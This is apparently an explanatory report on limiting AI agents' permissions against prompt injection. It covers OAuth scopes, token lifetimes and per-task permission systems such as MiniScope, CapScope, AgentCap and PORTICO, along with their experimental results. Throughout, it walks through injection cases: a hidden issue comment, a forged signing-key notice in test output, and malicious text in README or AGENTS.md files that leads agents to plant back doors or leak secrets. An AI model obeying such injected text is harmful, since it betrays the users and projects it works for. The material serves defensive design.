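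Some tasks, such as sorting an inbox or answering questions about a calendar, require the user's private data. For these, the operator should make access read-only where possible and limit it to the relevant mailbox or folder. Anthropic says that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that can change a live system. Read-only access doesn't prevent data theft, so the operator still needs to limit outgoing traffic tightly.

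An agent that reads untrusted text should not hold deployment or payment credentials. Releases and payments are hard to reverse, and the agent rarely needs to make one while it is still reading. If it must start a payment, the user can authorise that one transaction instead of handing over a reusable credential. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties the user's signed consent to the contents of a transaction, which should prevent the agent from using that consent to buy something else. Other researchers have extended the protocol so that each consent works only once.

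Government guidance also treats such actions separately. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to CyberScoop, the guidance calls for a person to approve high-impact actions and makes system designers, rather than the agent, responsible for deciding which actions those are.

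### Scopes, audiences and lifetimes

Many services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets users give a program limited access without revealing their passwords. The user logs in at the service and approves a list of scopes, and the service gives the program a token that works only for those scopes. A calendar service might have one scope for reading events and another for changing them.

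*Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that scopes are too coarse for agents because they specify a kind of operation but not its details. A scope for making bank transfers doesn't fix the recipient or the amount, so the bank can't distinguish a transfer the user wanted from one an attacker injected. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes holding a valid token from having authority for a specific request. Some services let users restrict a token to particular resources. GitHub's fine-grained tokens, for example, cover only the repositories and types of operation the user selects.

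A token's audience is the service that should accept it. As *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes, OAuth lets a program name the intended service when it requests a token, and the issuer can then restrict the token to that service. Other services that check the audience will reject it. This helps when an agent connects to many tools, because a malicious tool can't use the token it receives at those other services. The restriction doesn't help if injected text leads the agent to misuse the token at the intended service.

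A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful. *The Agent Access Model*, which Silverlock wrote for the network company Cloudflare, argues that a credential should last only as long as the task, which for an agent is often minutes. Any copies left behind stop working when the task ends. But an injected command can do damage within seconds, so even a ten-minute token offers little protection during the task. Long tasks also need a way to renew the token. Silverlock wants each renewal to check the task's original limits, so that an agent can't gain permissions or extra time by renewing.

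The issuer can also bind a token to a cryptographic key that the harness holds. Each request must then include proof that the sender has the key, so a copied token is useless without it. In the OAuth version, the proof covers the request's method and address but not its body. The harness therefore has to check the body, and an attacker can still misuse the token if injected text causes the harness to send an approved type of request.

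The token that Cowork gives each session permits less than the user's own credentials. Revoking it doesn't affect the user's login, so someone who suspects an injection can cut off the agent immediately and keep working. If the agent shared the user's token, revoking it would also disconnect the user and every other program that uses it.

### Decisions for the five credentials

For the bug fix, the developer's launch script already withholds three of the five credentials. The other two stay behind the proxy, but in a narrower form.

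| Credential | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Use through the proxy, with a separate key for this agent and a spending limit | The agent can't work without the model, and no scope can restrict what it sends there |
| GitHub token | Replace with a token for this library that expires within a day, and use through the proxy | The agent has to push a branch and open a pull request, but only in one repository |
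| Private registry token | Withhold | The library uses only public packages |
| AWS keys | Withhold | Neither the fix nor the tests use the cloud account |
| Publishing token | Withhold | The developer can release a new version after reviewing the fix, and users may install a bad release before anyone notices |

The new GitHub token can read the library's issues, change its code and open pull requests. The proxy's branch rule is still useful, because the token can change code on any branch the developer hasn't protected.

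The developer should also check what a push can trigger. Many projects have an automated job on GitHub that publishes a release when somebody pushes a version tag. If this library has one, the GitHub token could let the agent release a package by pushing a tag, even though the agent has no publishing token. The proxy should therefore refuse pushes of tags as well as pushes to other branches.

### Choosing permissions from the task description

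One developer can choose the permissions for each task by hand, but a company that runs thousands of agent tasks a day can't. Companies often give each agent every permission its role might require. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether software could choose a smaller set for each task.

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan trained a small classifier to predict from a task's description which of 15 permissions it needs. The dataset had 600 task prompts for a fictional company with six departments, 500 for training and 100 for testing. One pass generated the prompts, and a separate pass labelled each with the minimum permissions it needed. The labels agreed closely with a human review of 60 prompts.

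Each permission has a weight of 3, 2 or 1 depending on its risk. There are four with weight 3, eight with weight 2 and three with weight 1, so an agent with every permission has an exposure of

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31

Noyan compared this maximum with what remained under the classifier and under a role ceiling, which is a fixed list of permissions for each department.

| What limits the agent | Average exposure removed, out of 31 | Share removed | Tasks that lose a permission they need |
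|---|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier accounts for almost all of the reduction. Adding the ceiling to it changed the result for only two tasks, and in both the ceiling removed a permission the task needed.

Suppose a task must query a database and send the result to a web service. The two permissions weigh 3 each, so an agent with only those two has an exposure of 6, and the system has removed 25 of 31, or 81%. If the classifier wrongly withholds the web permission, the exposure falls to 3 and the share removed rises to 90%, but the agent can no longer do its job. Because this mistake raises the score, the share removed means little without the number of tasks that lose a permission they need.

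That number is high. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a deployable system should withhold a needed permission on fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that about nine in ten of the permissions it grants are necessary. No configuration met both conditions. At the standard settings, Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, withheld a needed permission on fewer tasks (11%) but granted more unnecessary permissions. When the classifier withholds a needed permission, the task fails or the agent has to request the permission from a person. If people approve such requests as readily as Claude Code users approve permission prompts, some of the removed exposure will return.

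The classifier rarely granted much more than a task needed. On average, unnecessary permissions made up about 0.5 of the 4.9 points of exposure that remained. Most of the rest was authority the agent needed for its work, which an injected instruction could still cause it to misuse.

All 600 prompts described legitimate tasks, so the results measure how much unnecessary permission the system removed, not how many attacks it stopped. Noyan warns that the classifier will grant too much if an attacker can influence the task description. In the bug-fix example, the developer's request, "fix the bug in this issue", would be safe to classify. If the harness added the issue's raw text to the description, the attacker could use the hidden comment to claim that the fix requires cloud access, and the classifier might grant it.

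### Computing the smallest set of scopes

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid predicting permissions from a description. Their system, MiniScope, works from the agent's plan, which lists the operations the agent intends to perform. It also uses each service's public documentation, which states which scopes permit which operations. MiniScope then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent submits its plan.
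2. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that permits every operation in the plan, taking into account any scopes the user has already granted.
3. If the plan needs new scopes, the user can allow them once, for the session or permanently, or refuse.
4. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and adds the real credential only if the call passes.

The cost of a scope s, written c(s), is the number of operations it permits. With x(s) equal to 1 if the solver selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't, the problem is to

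minimise Σ c(s) × x(s)

such that at least one selected scope permits each operation in the plan.

Picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately can select scopes the agent doesn't need. Suppose the agent needs to perform operations A and B. Scope P covers three operations, including A but not B, and scope Q covers five, including both. No other scope covers A or B. This method selects P for A and Q for B, even though Q alone is enough. Overlaps are common in practice, and 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations have more than one line of scopes that could authorise them.

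Zhu and colleagues applied the solver to nine connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered at the time. Six requested more access than their advertised tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 operations where 32 were enough, and the excess included changing and deleting email even though the interface labeled the connector read-only. Claude's Google Drive connector requested scopes covering 45 operations where 27 were enough, although one of the scopes was optional. Approving either request would have made more operations available to an injected instruction with no benefit to the user.

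The solver added 1% to 6% to the time a task took. When commercial language models chose the scopes, they found the optimal set in only 70% to 83% of cases. The burden on users was larger. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, the user had to confirm permissions for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was.

MiniScope treats the agent's plan as untrusted, but it relies on the user to notice a bad one. In one of the paper's examples, an email contains an instruction to delete the email after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope requests full access to the mailbox, and the user can refuse. If the user had already granted that scope, the deletion would go ahead without a prompt. The GitHub attack would pose the same problem, because reading a file is the same operation whether the repository is public or private. Zhu and colleagues suggest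 also checking the details of each call, such as which channel a message goes to, but warn that finer permissions could lead to more prompts and less careful approval.

### Minimal sets that cannot be ranked

MiniScope's solver returns one answer because it gives every scope a single weight. Xu (2026) argues in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* that this can hide a real choice. A set of permissions that is sufficient for a task is minimal if no other sufficient set permits only part of what it permits. A task can have several minimal sets, each of which permits something the others don't, so none is narrower than the rest.

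Xu used the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish to measure how often a task has more than one minimal set of permissions. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office and cloud services, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks did, depending on the type of access. For Google, 3.2% did. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the rates could differ for the work that agents actually do.

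One example is reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Either of two scopes is sufficient:

| Scope | Operations permitted | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigQuery | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| Read-only access to Google's cloud platform | 565 | 61 | 27 |

A solver that counts operations, as MiniScope's does, would choose the first scope, which permits more than twice as many changes. The better choice depends on what else the agent can do. If it has no way to send data out, the extra read access does little harm and the second scope is safer. If it can post in public, the second scope's wider access to private data may be the greater danger.

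Vendors' risk ratings often don't help identify the narrower permission. Microsoft gives its highest level, 4, to two permissions that are each enough to manage OAuth grants, although one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) and the other 11. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request. Vendors could also add intermediate permissions, so that operators don't have to choose between a broad scope and one that fits the task poorly.

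Letting the model choose is not a reliable substitute. Xu gave six leading models both minimal and larger sets and told them to choose the one that granted the least extra authority. They chose a minimal set 99% of the time, but in 22% of decisions another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) found that labelling each tool with its privilege level reduced premature use of overly powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. They recommend such labels as an easy addition to enforcement, since the model can still ignore them.

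### The agent's own identity or the user's

A service also has to determine whose permissions to apply. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates identity, which establishes who is acting for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority given to the agent. In the simplest arrangement, the agent presents the user's own token, and the service treats the agent as the user.

The case for having an agent act as the user is that existing access rules keep working. If an employee may not read the payroll files, an agent that uses the employee's identity can't read them either. AWS warns that when an agent drops the user's identity, other services can't enforce that user's restrictions, and every call runs with the agent's permissions. A company-wide agent with broad permissions then becomes a confused deputy, because an employee without access to payroll can get it to look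 up a salary.

The objection to giving an agent the user's credentials is that it gets far more access than it needs, as in the GitHub attack, and nobody can later tell its actions from the user's. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that replaying the user's token destroys the accountability that OAuth was meant to provide. If the agent has its own identity, its actions are logged separately, and an administrator can reduce or cancel its access without changing the user's. The six agencies' guidance recommends a verified identity for each agent and short-lived credentials.

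The two approaches can be combined. In an on-behalf-of exchange, the agent presents both its own credential and the user's token to the server that issues tokens. The server returns a new token that names the user and the agent in separate fields, so the receiving service can check both. Silverlock would limit the agent to permissions that appear in all three of these places:

permitted = task's approved list ∩ user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

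The agent can't exceed the user's authority or use the parts of it that the task doesn't need. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also proposes that the token specify the permitted tools and network destinations, a budget and an expiry time. But naming both the user and the agent in the token doesn't narrow the agent's access unless the issuing server applies such limits. A token that names the agent but still carries all the user's scopes improves the logs without reducing what the agent can do.

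This works less well when one agent serves several people. Silverlock gives the example of Alice, who may see revenue data, and Bob, who may not. If the agent summarises a discussion using Alice's data and Bob then asks about it, a correct answer could leak the figures. The operator can run a separate agent for each person or limit a shared agent to data everyone may see, but both options make the agent less useful. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves the problem completely.

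Standards are still developing. NIST, the American standards institute, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). Anthropic's engineers expect the answer may be "a blend of the two".

Because the library is public, the developer could have the agent fix the bug from its own GitHub account, with no rights over any of the developer's repositories. Like any outside contributor, the agent would copy the library into its own account, push the fix there and open a pull request. Even if the proxy failed completely, an attacker who injected instructions could use that account only to change the agent's copy and post public text under the agent's name.

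## Fixing an agent's permissions before it reads, and revoking them afterwards

Narrow tokens limit what outside services accept from an agent, but much of an agent's work, such as editing files in the repository and running commands in the sandbox, needs no credential. The hidden comment in the bug report could contain an instruction to add a back door to the library, and the agent could do so with the write access it already has for the repair. A harness can restrict such actions by checking every tool call against a list of permissions. For this to work, the attacker must have no influence over the list, and a permission should not outlast the part of the task that needed it.

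### A separate list for each agent

Many harnesses divide a task among several agents. An orchestrator plans the work and delegates parts of it to sub-agents, each a separate model session with its own conversation. If all the agents share one list of permissions, the list must cover everything any of them needs, so an agent that only needs to run the tests can also edit the source code.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, which gives each agent its own list of permissions. CapScope fixes these lists for the whole task before any agent opens a file. It stores them in the harness, outside the text that the model reads and writes.

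Each permission is a capability, which CapScope represents as a pair:

c = (e, φ)

Here e is an effect type, either Read, Write or Exec (running a shell command), and φ is a predicate, a test that returns true or false for a tool call's arguments. The capability covers a call if the tool's effect type is e and φ returns true for the call's arguments.

For files, the predicate tests whether the path is inside a given folder, after resolving symbolic links and any ".." in the path. CapScope splits a compound shell command into its parts, and each part must begin with a permitted program and arguments. Permission to run pytest, which runs Python tests, therefore doesn't cover a second command joined to it with "&&".

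CapScope lets every agent run commands that search or list files, such as grep and find, even outside the folders that the agent's Read capabilities cover. CapScope therefore can't keep a credentials file secret, and Bouras and colleagues leave that to a sandbox. The design differs from Hardy's capabilities because the model still refers to files by name and the harness checks whether the name is allowed.

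### Minting, deriving and invoking

Three rules govern where capabilities come from and what they permit:

1. **Mint.** Before the agents start, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files and folders, but none of their contents. It proposes the capabilities the task will need. Ordinary code validates the proposal and freezes it as the ceiling for the task. The orchestrator gets its own set within this ceiling, which may be read-only.
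2. **Derive.** When an agent delegates work, it requests capabilities for the sub-agent. CapScope grants those that fit within the limit on the delegating agent and drops the rest.
3. **Invoke.** Before each tool call, CapScope looks for a capability that covers the call in the list of the agent making it. If it finds none, it blocks the call and returns a refusal to the model.

A requested capability (e, φ′) fits within an existing one (e, φ) if every argument that φ′ accepts is one that φ accepts too:

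φ′(a) ⇒ φ(a), for all a

An agent with write access to the folder "src" can therefore give a sub-agent write access to one file in it, but an agent with access to only one file can't grant access to the whole folder. The orchestrator can grant any permission within the task's ceiling, so it can let a sub-agent edit files even if it can't edit them itself. Any other agent can grant only permissions covered by its own list.

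No rule lets injected text raise the ceiling. A tool call runs only if the agent already has a capability that covers it. Every capability comes from the ceiling or from narrowing part of it, and CapScope freezes the ceiling before it lets in any file contents. Text read later can change which calls the model proposes and which capabilities the model requests for sub-agents, but CapScope checks both against existing limits.

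There are two possible ways around this. First, if a task needs something outside the ceiling, the harness can ask the user to approve one more capability, and people tend to approve such requests. Bouras and colleagues turned this option off in their experiment. Second, the minting step reads file names, which strangers who contribute to a project can choose. The experiment didn't cover attacks through file names.

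Freezing permissions this early also forces the model to guess what the task requires. A request to "fix the bug in this issue" doesn't identify the faulty file, and the model can't open the issue during the minting step to find out. So the ceiling would probably have to include write access to all the library's source code.

### A test runner that cannot edit source code

Bouras and colleagues illustrate the design with a developer who asks for a login module's failing tests to be fixed. The ceiling lets agents read the project, write to its "src" folder and run two checking tools, one of them pytest. The orchestrator delegates the test run to a runner, which can read the test files and run pytest but has no Write capability. It later delegates the fix to a patcher, which can write to "src".

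An attacker has tampered with a test fixture, which is code that prepares data for the tests. When the tests run, their output includes what looks like an automated notice that a signing key has changed, with a new value to put in "src/auth/keys.py". The attacker knows this value and could use it to forge logins. The runner's model treats the notice as genuine and tries to make the edit.

| Runner's tool call | One fixed list for all tasks | One list written for this task | CapScope |
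|---|---|---|---|
| Read the test file | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Run pytest, which prints the notice | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write the new key to the source file | Allowed, because no rule forbids this ordinary path | Allowed, because the repair requires writing to "src" | Blocked, because the runner has no Write capability |

After the refusal, the runner may report the requested edit to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator then gives the edit to the patcher as a subtask, CapScope will allow it.

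The attacker in this example could also have the fixture overwrite the key file directly. Pytest runs the fixture as code, so the write would not need a tool call that CapScope could check. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that a permitted command can run untrusted project code and say that a sandbox is still necessary. To prevent this write, the sandbox around the runner would have to mount the source folder read-only.

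### Three hundred repairs under attack

The researchers implemented CapScope on Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents, and tested it on five small Python projects. Each project had one bug, such as an off-by-one error in a date range, and a test suite that failed because of it. An orchestrator, a runner, a patcher and a verifier worked on each repair, all using the model qwen3.5-flash.

Every run included an injection. The malicious text called for running a utility in the project or writing to a project file, which might be reasonable in another task but had no place in this one. It appeared in one of five places: the README, the AGENTS.md file of instructions for agents, a skill file (a reusable prompt stored in the project), a comment in the source code, or the output of the tests. The researchers tried each combination of project and place three times under four sets of permissions,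 so there were

4 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 300 runs

The injected action left a distinctive mark on the disk, so the researchers didn't need the agents' logs to tell whether it had run.

| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list for all tasks | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One list written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
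| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list blocked familiar dangerous actions, such as reading SSH keys or running curl, but it made almost no difference because the injected actions were ordinary project work. The list written for each task removed some of the permissions the attacks needed, but every agent still shared the rest.

| Where the injection was | Ran with one list for the task | Ran with CapScope |
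|---|---|---|
| README | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| AGENTS.md | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Skill file | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Source comment | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Test output | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The orchestrator normally reads the first three of these, which account for 22 of the 30 runs by which CapScope improved on the shared list. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from restricting the orchestrator rather than from the separation between runner and patcher that the worked example illustrates.

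The model proposed the injected action in 34 of CapScope's 75 runs, but the logs contain an allowed attack call for only three of those 34. CapScope didn't make the model less likely to propose the injected action.

### The attacks that succeeded and the repairs that failed

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues give two explanations for such failures. A sub-agent's capability can be wider than its subtask needs, for example covering a folder instead of one file. Injected text can also influence how the orchestrator describes a subtask, so that the orchestrator, or the code that fills in missing permissions, selects a capability the attacker wants. In both cases the action is within the ceiling, and CapScope correctly enforces a capability that should not have been granted.

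CapScope also failed to complete seven repairs:

- In two, the minting step left out the write access that the repair needed.
- In two, the runner found the right edit but couldn't make it, and the orchestrator didn't pass it to the patcher.
- In three, the tests passed, but the session ran past its 15-minute limit and counted as a failure.

Only the first two failures came from a ceiling that was too narrow.

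CapScope runs took more than twice as long on average as runs with ambient authority, partly because five reached the time limit. The median CapScope run took 208 seconds. Models also kept retrying after a refusal, with repeated attempts in 27 of the 34 runs in which the model proposed the injected action. A user who was present could stop the retries, but the experiment had no user. Every run included an attack, so the experiment doesn't show how much CapScope slows ordinary work.

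Five small repairs and one model are limited evidence for how results would look on large projects, where more must be guessed at the minting step. Even for tasks like these, the true attack rate could be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence, if the runs were independent. The researchers also used the same malicious text in all five places, whereas a determined attacker would tailor it to the agent likely to read it and might try to influence how the orchestrator delegates.

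### A larger test with stronger models

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) tested a related design on many more attacks. Its system, AgentCap, issues a signed token for each approved tool call. The token specifies the agent, action, resource and session, along with an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls. An agent can pass a token to a sub-agent it supervises, but only for the same action and resource, and never with a longer lifetime or a higher call limit. AgentCap also checks whether sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, came from a trusted source.

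The researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with 949 attacked cases.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% and 5.1% | 73.6% and 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.2% and 0% | 75.7% and 75.0% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced the share of tasks completed by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4.

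The attacks that still succeeded on GPT-4o fell into three groups. Some aimed only to change the text of the model's answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, and the rest used a value from a field that the policy hadn't labelled as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao count the last two groups as gaps in the policy, because AgentCap enforced the rules it had.

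They wrote those policies by hand after reading the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks, and froze them before the test. An operator who can't see users' requests in advance would find this harder. They compared these policies with Progent, in which a model generates the policy for each task. On GPT-4o, Progent stopped about as many attacks, but agents completed only 59.6% of user tasks under attack. Its policies often limited arguments to values the model had anticipated from the request, which blocked legitimate calls. The tests did not include attackers who adapted to the defence.

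### Permissions that outlast their purpose

AgentCap's tokens can expire quickly. In the researchers' banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, but CapScope's ceiling lasts for the whole session. A sub-agent that needs to write to a file for two minutes keeps that permission until its own session ends, and anything it reads in the meantime can lead it to misuse the permission.

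Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a way to measure this. At each step t, let A(t) be the set of permissions the agent could use and P(t) the set it needs at that step. The exposure over a task is the number of unnecessary permissions, added up over all the steps:

exposure = Σ |A(t) \ P(t)|

Suppose an agent reads a file, then changes a setting, then sends a message, and each step needs one permission.

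| When the agent has each permission | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Exposure | Part due to permissions already used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the whole task | Read, change, send | Read, change, send | Read, change, send | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 3 |
| From first use onwards | Read | Read, change | Read, change, send | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Only during its own step | Read | Change | Send | 0 | 0 |

The list for the whole task has the highest exposure, even though it contains only permissions the task needs. Granting each permission only when the agent first needs it halves the total exposure, but the agent still keeps permissions it has finished with until they expire or are revoked.

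In a small test, Yu and colleagues had Qwen2 7B handle a simulated email task. After the agent sent an approved message, it received a fake delivery receipt that contained a request to send another message to an outside address. The agent tried to send the second message in all 12 attacked runs. It succeeded in the nine runs where it still had permission to send, and failed in the three where the permission had expired. The test used only one task and one model, and the researchers told the system in advance which permission each step required, which a real harness would have to work out.

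Deployed products often keep permissions for much longer than one task. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined eight coding agents and found that several reuse a user's earlier approvals in later tasks and sessions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-running agents, found many methods for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them or letting them expire.

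### Grants that end with the subgoal

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, uses the title phrase to name a temporary permission that an agent can still use after the part of the task that justified it has ended. Santos-Grueiro built PORTICO, a program that sits between the model and its tools, to remove such permissions.

PORTICO works from a written contract for each task. The contract lists the permissions the agent starts with, the only extra ones it may request, the events that end each extra permission, and the actions that PORTICO always refuses.

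When PORTICO approves a request, it creates a handle, an opaque reference tied to one task, one resource, one kind of action and one episode (the period for which the grant is valid). The tools that read and write files accept handles instead of paths, so knowing a file's name isn't enough to open it. This design is closer to Hardy's idea than CapScope's lookup is.

In Santos-Grueiro's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one source file and carry it through to a second file, which handles serialisation (converting data for storage or transmission):

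1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test file and the command that runs those tests.
2. It tries to read some notes about packaging. PORTICO refuses, because the contract doesn't allow it.
3. It requests access to the serialisation file. The contract lists this as an optional extra, so PORTICO creates handles for reading and writing it.
4. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file.
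5. The tests pass. PORTICO ends the episode, cancels the handles and removes them from the list of tools that the model sees next.
6. The agent tries an old handle again. PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

To determine when an episode ends, PORTICO uses only events from trusted sources, such as a test run that it started itself, a change of phase in the workflow, or a decision by a logged-in user. If the model writes that a subgoal is complete or that it needs more time, PORTICO treats the statement as untrusted text.

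Revoking a permission, like deleting a credential file, doesn't erase what the agent has already read. Revocation is therefore more useful for permissions to change things than for permissions to read them.

### Reuse after the episode ends

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a copy that never withdrew a grant. Both started with the same permissions and issued the same grants at the same points. In ten runs each, both completed every task and stayed within the contract. The agent then tried to reread a file after its episode had ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the copy allowed all ten.

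This result follows almost directly from the design, since the copy lacked only the feature under test. It confirms that the mechanism works and that checks made when a permission is granted can't replace it. It doesn't show how often a real attack would exploit a leftover permission. A follow-up with Qwen3-Coder 30B was a little closer to a real attack. The model used a permission once and then, after the episode had ended, received a malicious instruction to use it again. The six cases covered changes to files, changes to Git's data and network requests. The copy carried out all six forbidden actions, and PORTICO carried out none.

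Temporary grants also make a strict starting list more practical. On 37 coding tasks with five runs each, agents with only their starting permissions succeeded 21% of the time. When they could request the extra permissions in the contract, they succeeded 87% of the time (161 of 185 runs). Agents with a fixed list of broad permissions succeeded 97% of the time (180 runs), but about 8% of their runs went outside the contract.

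Revocation can stop legitimate work. In additional tests based on real open-source projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 cases, while a version that kept its grants for the whole task completed all 42. Some contracts ended an episode too early or provided no trusted way to renew it, and sometimes the model didn't request a new grant.

PORTICO also hides cancelled permissions from the model, on the theory that a model shouldn't plan around tools it can't use. The evidence for hiding them is mixed. With the same checks but a longer list of options, models made 84 forbidden proposals instead of 67 on one set of tasks, but 39 instead of 48 on another. The checks blocked all of these proposals, so the protection came from checking each handle before use.

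### Approvals that change before the action

An approval can also become invalid between the check and the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the user hadn't approved, for example because the command shown to the user omitted some of its arguments. In the other five, the product still accepted the approval after the facts behind it had changed, for example after somebody rewrote an approved script.

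Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service carrying out an action recheck the approval in the same indivisible step. In one experiment, agents had to fix historical bugs in a Python library and publish the result. After each agent had read its approval to publish to the live repository, that approval was silently withdrawn. Three leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic made 12 attempts with each version of the publishing service. The version that checked only whether the code had changed published all 12 fixes without valid approval. All 12 passed their tests, so the problem would not have shown up in a measure of task success.

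A service that checked the approval at the time of publishing refused the request in all 12 runs. In 11 of them, the agent then published to a test site, which its instructions named as the fallback and which it had separate approval to use. In the other run, the agent stopped. A refusal therefore doesn't have to end the task if the agent has a permitted alternative.

### Two assumptions behind both systems

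CapScope and PORTICO can only refuse actions that pass through their checks, so both assume that every action does. Shell commands are the hardest to cover, because one command can start a program that does many other things. PORTICO tries to work out which files, network addresses and Git operations a command will involve, and it refuses a command it can't classify unless somebody approves it. CapScope permits any command that starts with a permitted prefix. Neither can check what a test suite does once it is running, so both also need a sandbox.

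The sandbox also has to protect CapScope's files from the agent. CapScope runs as an extension to the Pi toolkit, and according to Pi's documentation, an extension runs inside the Pi process with the same operating-system permissions. If a command the agent runs can alter CapScope's files, it could disable the checks in the next session.

The second assumption is that the written policy is right. CapScope has a model write it, and in two of the 75 runs the model left out a permission that the repair needed. PORTICO relies on people to write the contracts, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long this takes. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately put the wrong file in a contract, PORTICO granted access to that file. Santos-Grueiro also used each contract both to control the agent and to judge whether it had broken the rules. The lack of violations in the main tests therefore shows that PORTICO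 enforced its contracts, but can't show that the contracts were good.

Some current products offer a simpler form of per-agent permissions. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents lets a developer limit a sub-agent to certain tools, so a documentation reviewer, for example, can read and search files but not edit them. But if the main agent runs in a mode that skips some or all permission prompts, every sub-agent inherits that mode, and Anthropic says the developer can't override this for individual sub-agents.

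### The bug fix with permissions that expire

The developer could combine the two designs for the bug fix. Before any agent opens the issue, the harness uses the developer's request and the library's file names to set the maximum permissions. Each agent then receives some of those permissions, most of which end when its job does.

| Agent | What it may do | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|
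| Orchestrator | Read the issue and the repository | At the end of the task |
| Runner | Read the tests and run them | When the test run finishes |
| Patcher | Edit the source file that contains the bug | When the tests pass |
| Publisher | Push the new branch and open the pull request | When the pull request is open |

The orchestrator reads the hidden comment but can't edit a file, run a program from the project or push a change. If another injection reaches the patcher after the tests have passed, the patcher can no longer alter the fix.

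The proxy's rule about branches is still necessary because a CapScope rule for the publisher would match only the beginning of a command, and Git lets a user add more branches to the end of a push command. An injected instruction could therefore cause a push to a branch that isn't in the CapScope rule.

These permissions don't stop the orchestrator from passing on what it has read. The hidden comment is still in its conversation when it writes the patcher's instructions, so it could describe a back door as part of the repair. The patcher would then add the back door to the one file it may edit, before the tests pass, and every check would allow the change.

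## Separating the agent that reads from the step that writes

The orchestrator in the bug-fix example can pass an attack on because it both reads the stranger's issue and writes instructions for an agent that can edit code. A stricter design separates these jobs. One component reads the untrusted text, holds no secrets and can only propose changes. A separate step with a narrow write permission checks each proposal and applies those that pass. If this step is ordinary code, it contains no language model that an injected instruction could influence.

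GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) released as a public preview in June, follows this design. A developer writes a Markdown file describing a recurring job, such as sorting new issues or investigating failed tests, and a coding agent like Claude, Codex or GitHub Copilot carries it out.

### What ordinary GitHub Actions shares

Agentic Workflows runs on GitHub Actions, an automation service. When something happens in a repository, such as a push or a new issue, Actions starts a virtual machine called a runner and executes a list of steps on it. Projects use Actions to run tests and publish releases, so the steps often need credentials.

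GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that everything in an ordinary Actions job runs in one trust domain, so every process on the runner can see the tokens and keys in environment variables and configuration files. This is convenient for fixed scripts, but an agent hijacked by a malicious issue could collect these secrets and upload them or encode them in a public comment.

### One run, from issue to pull request

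Suppose the developer moves the bug fix from the laptop to Agentic Workflows. A compiler turns the developer's Markdown file into an Actions file that fixes the jobs, their permissions and the permitted network destinations before any run begins. In strict mode, it rejects a workflow that gives the agent write permission. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a run then goes through these stages:

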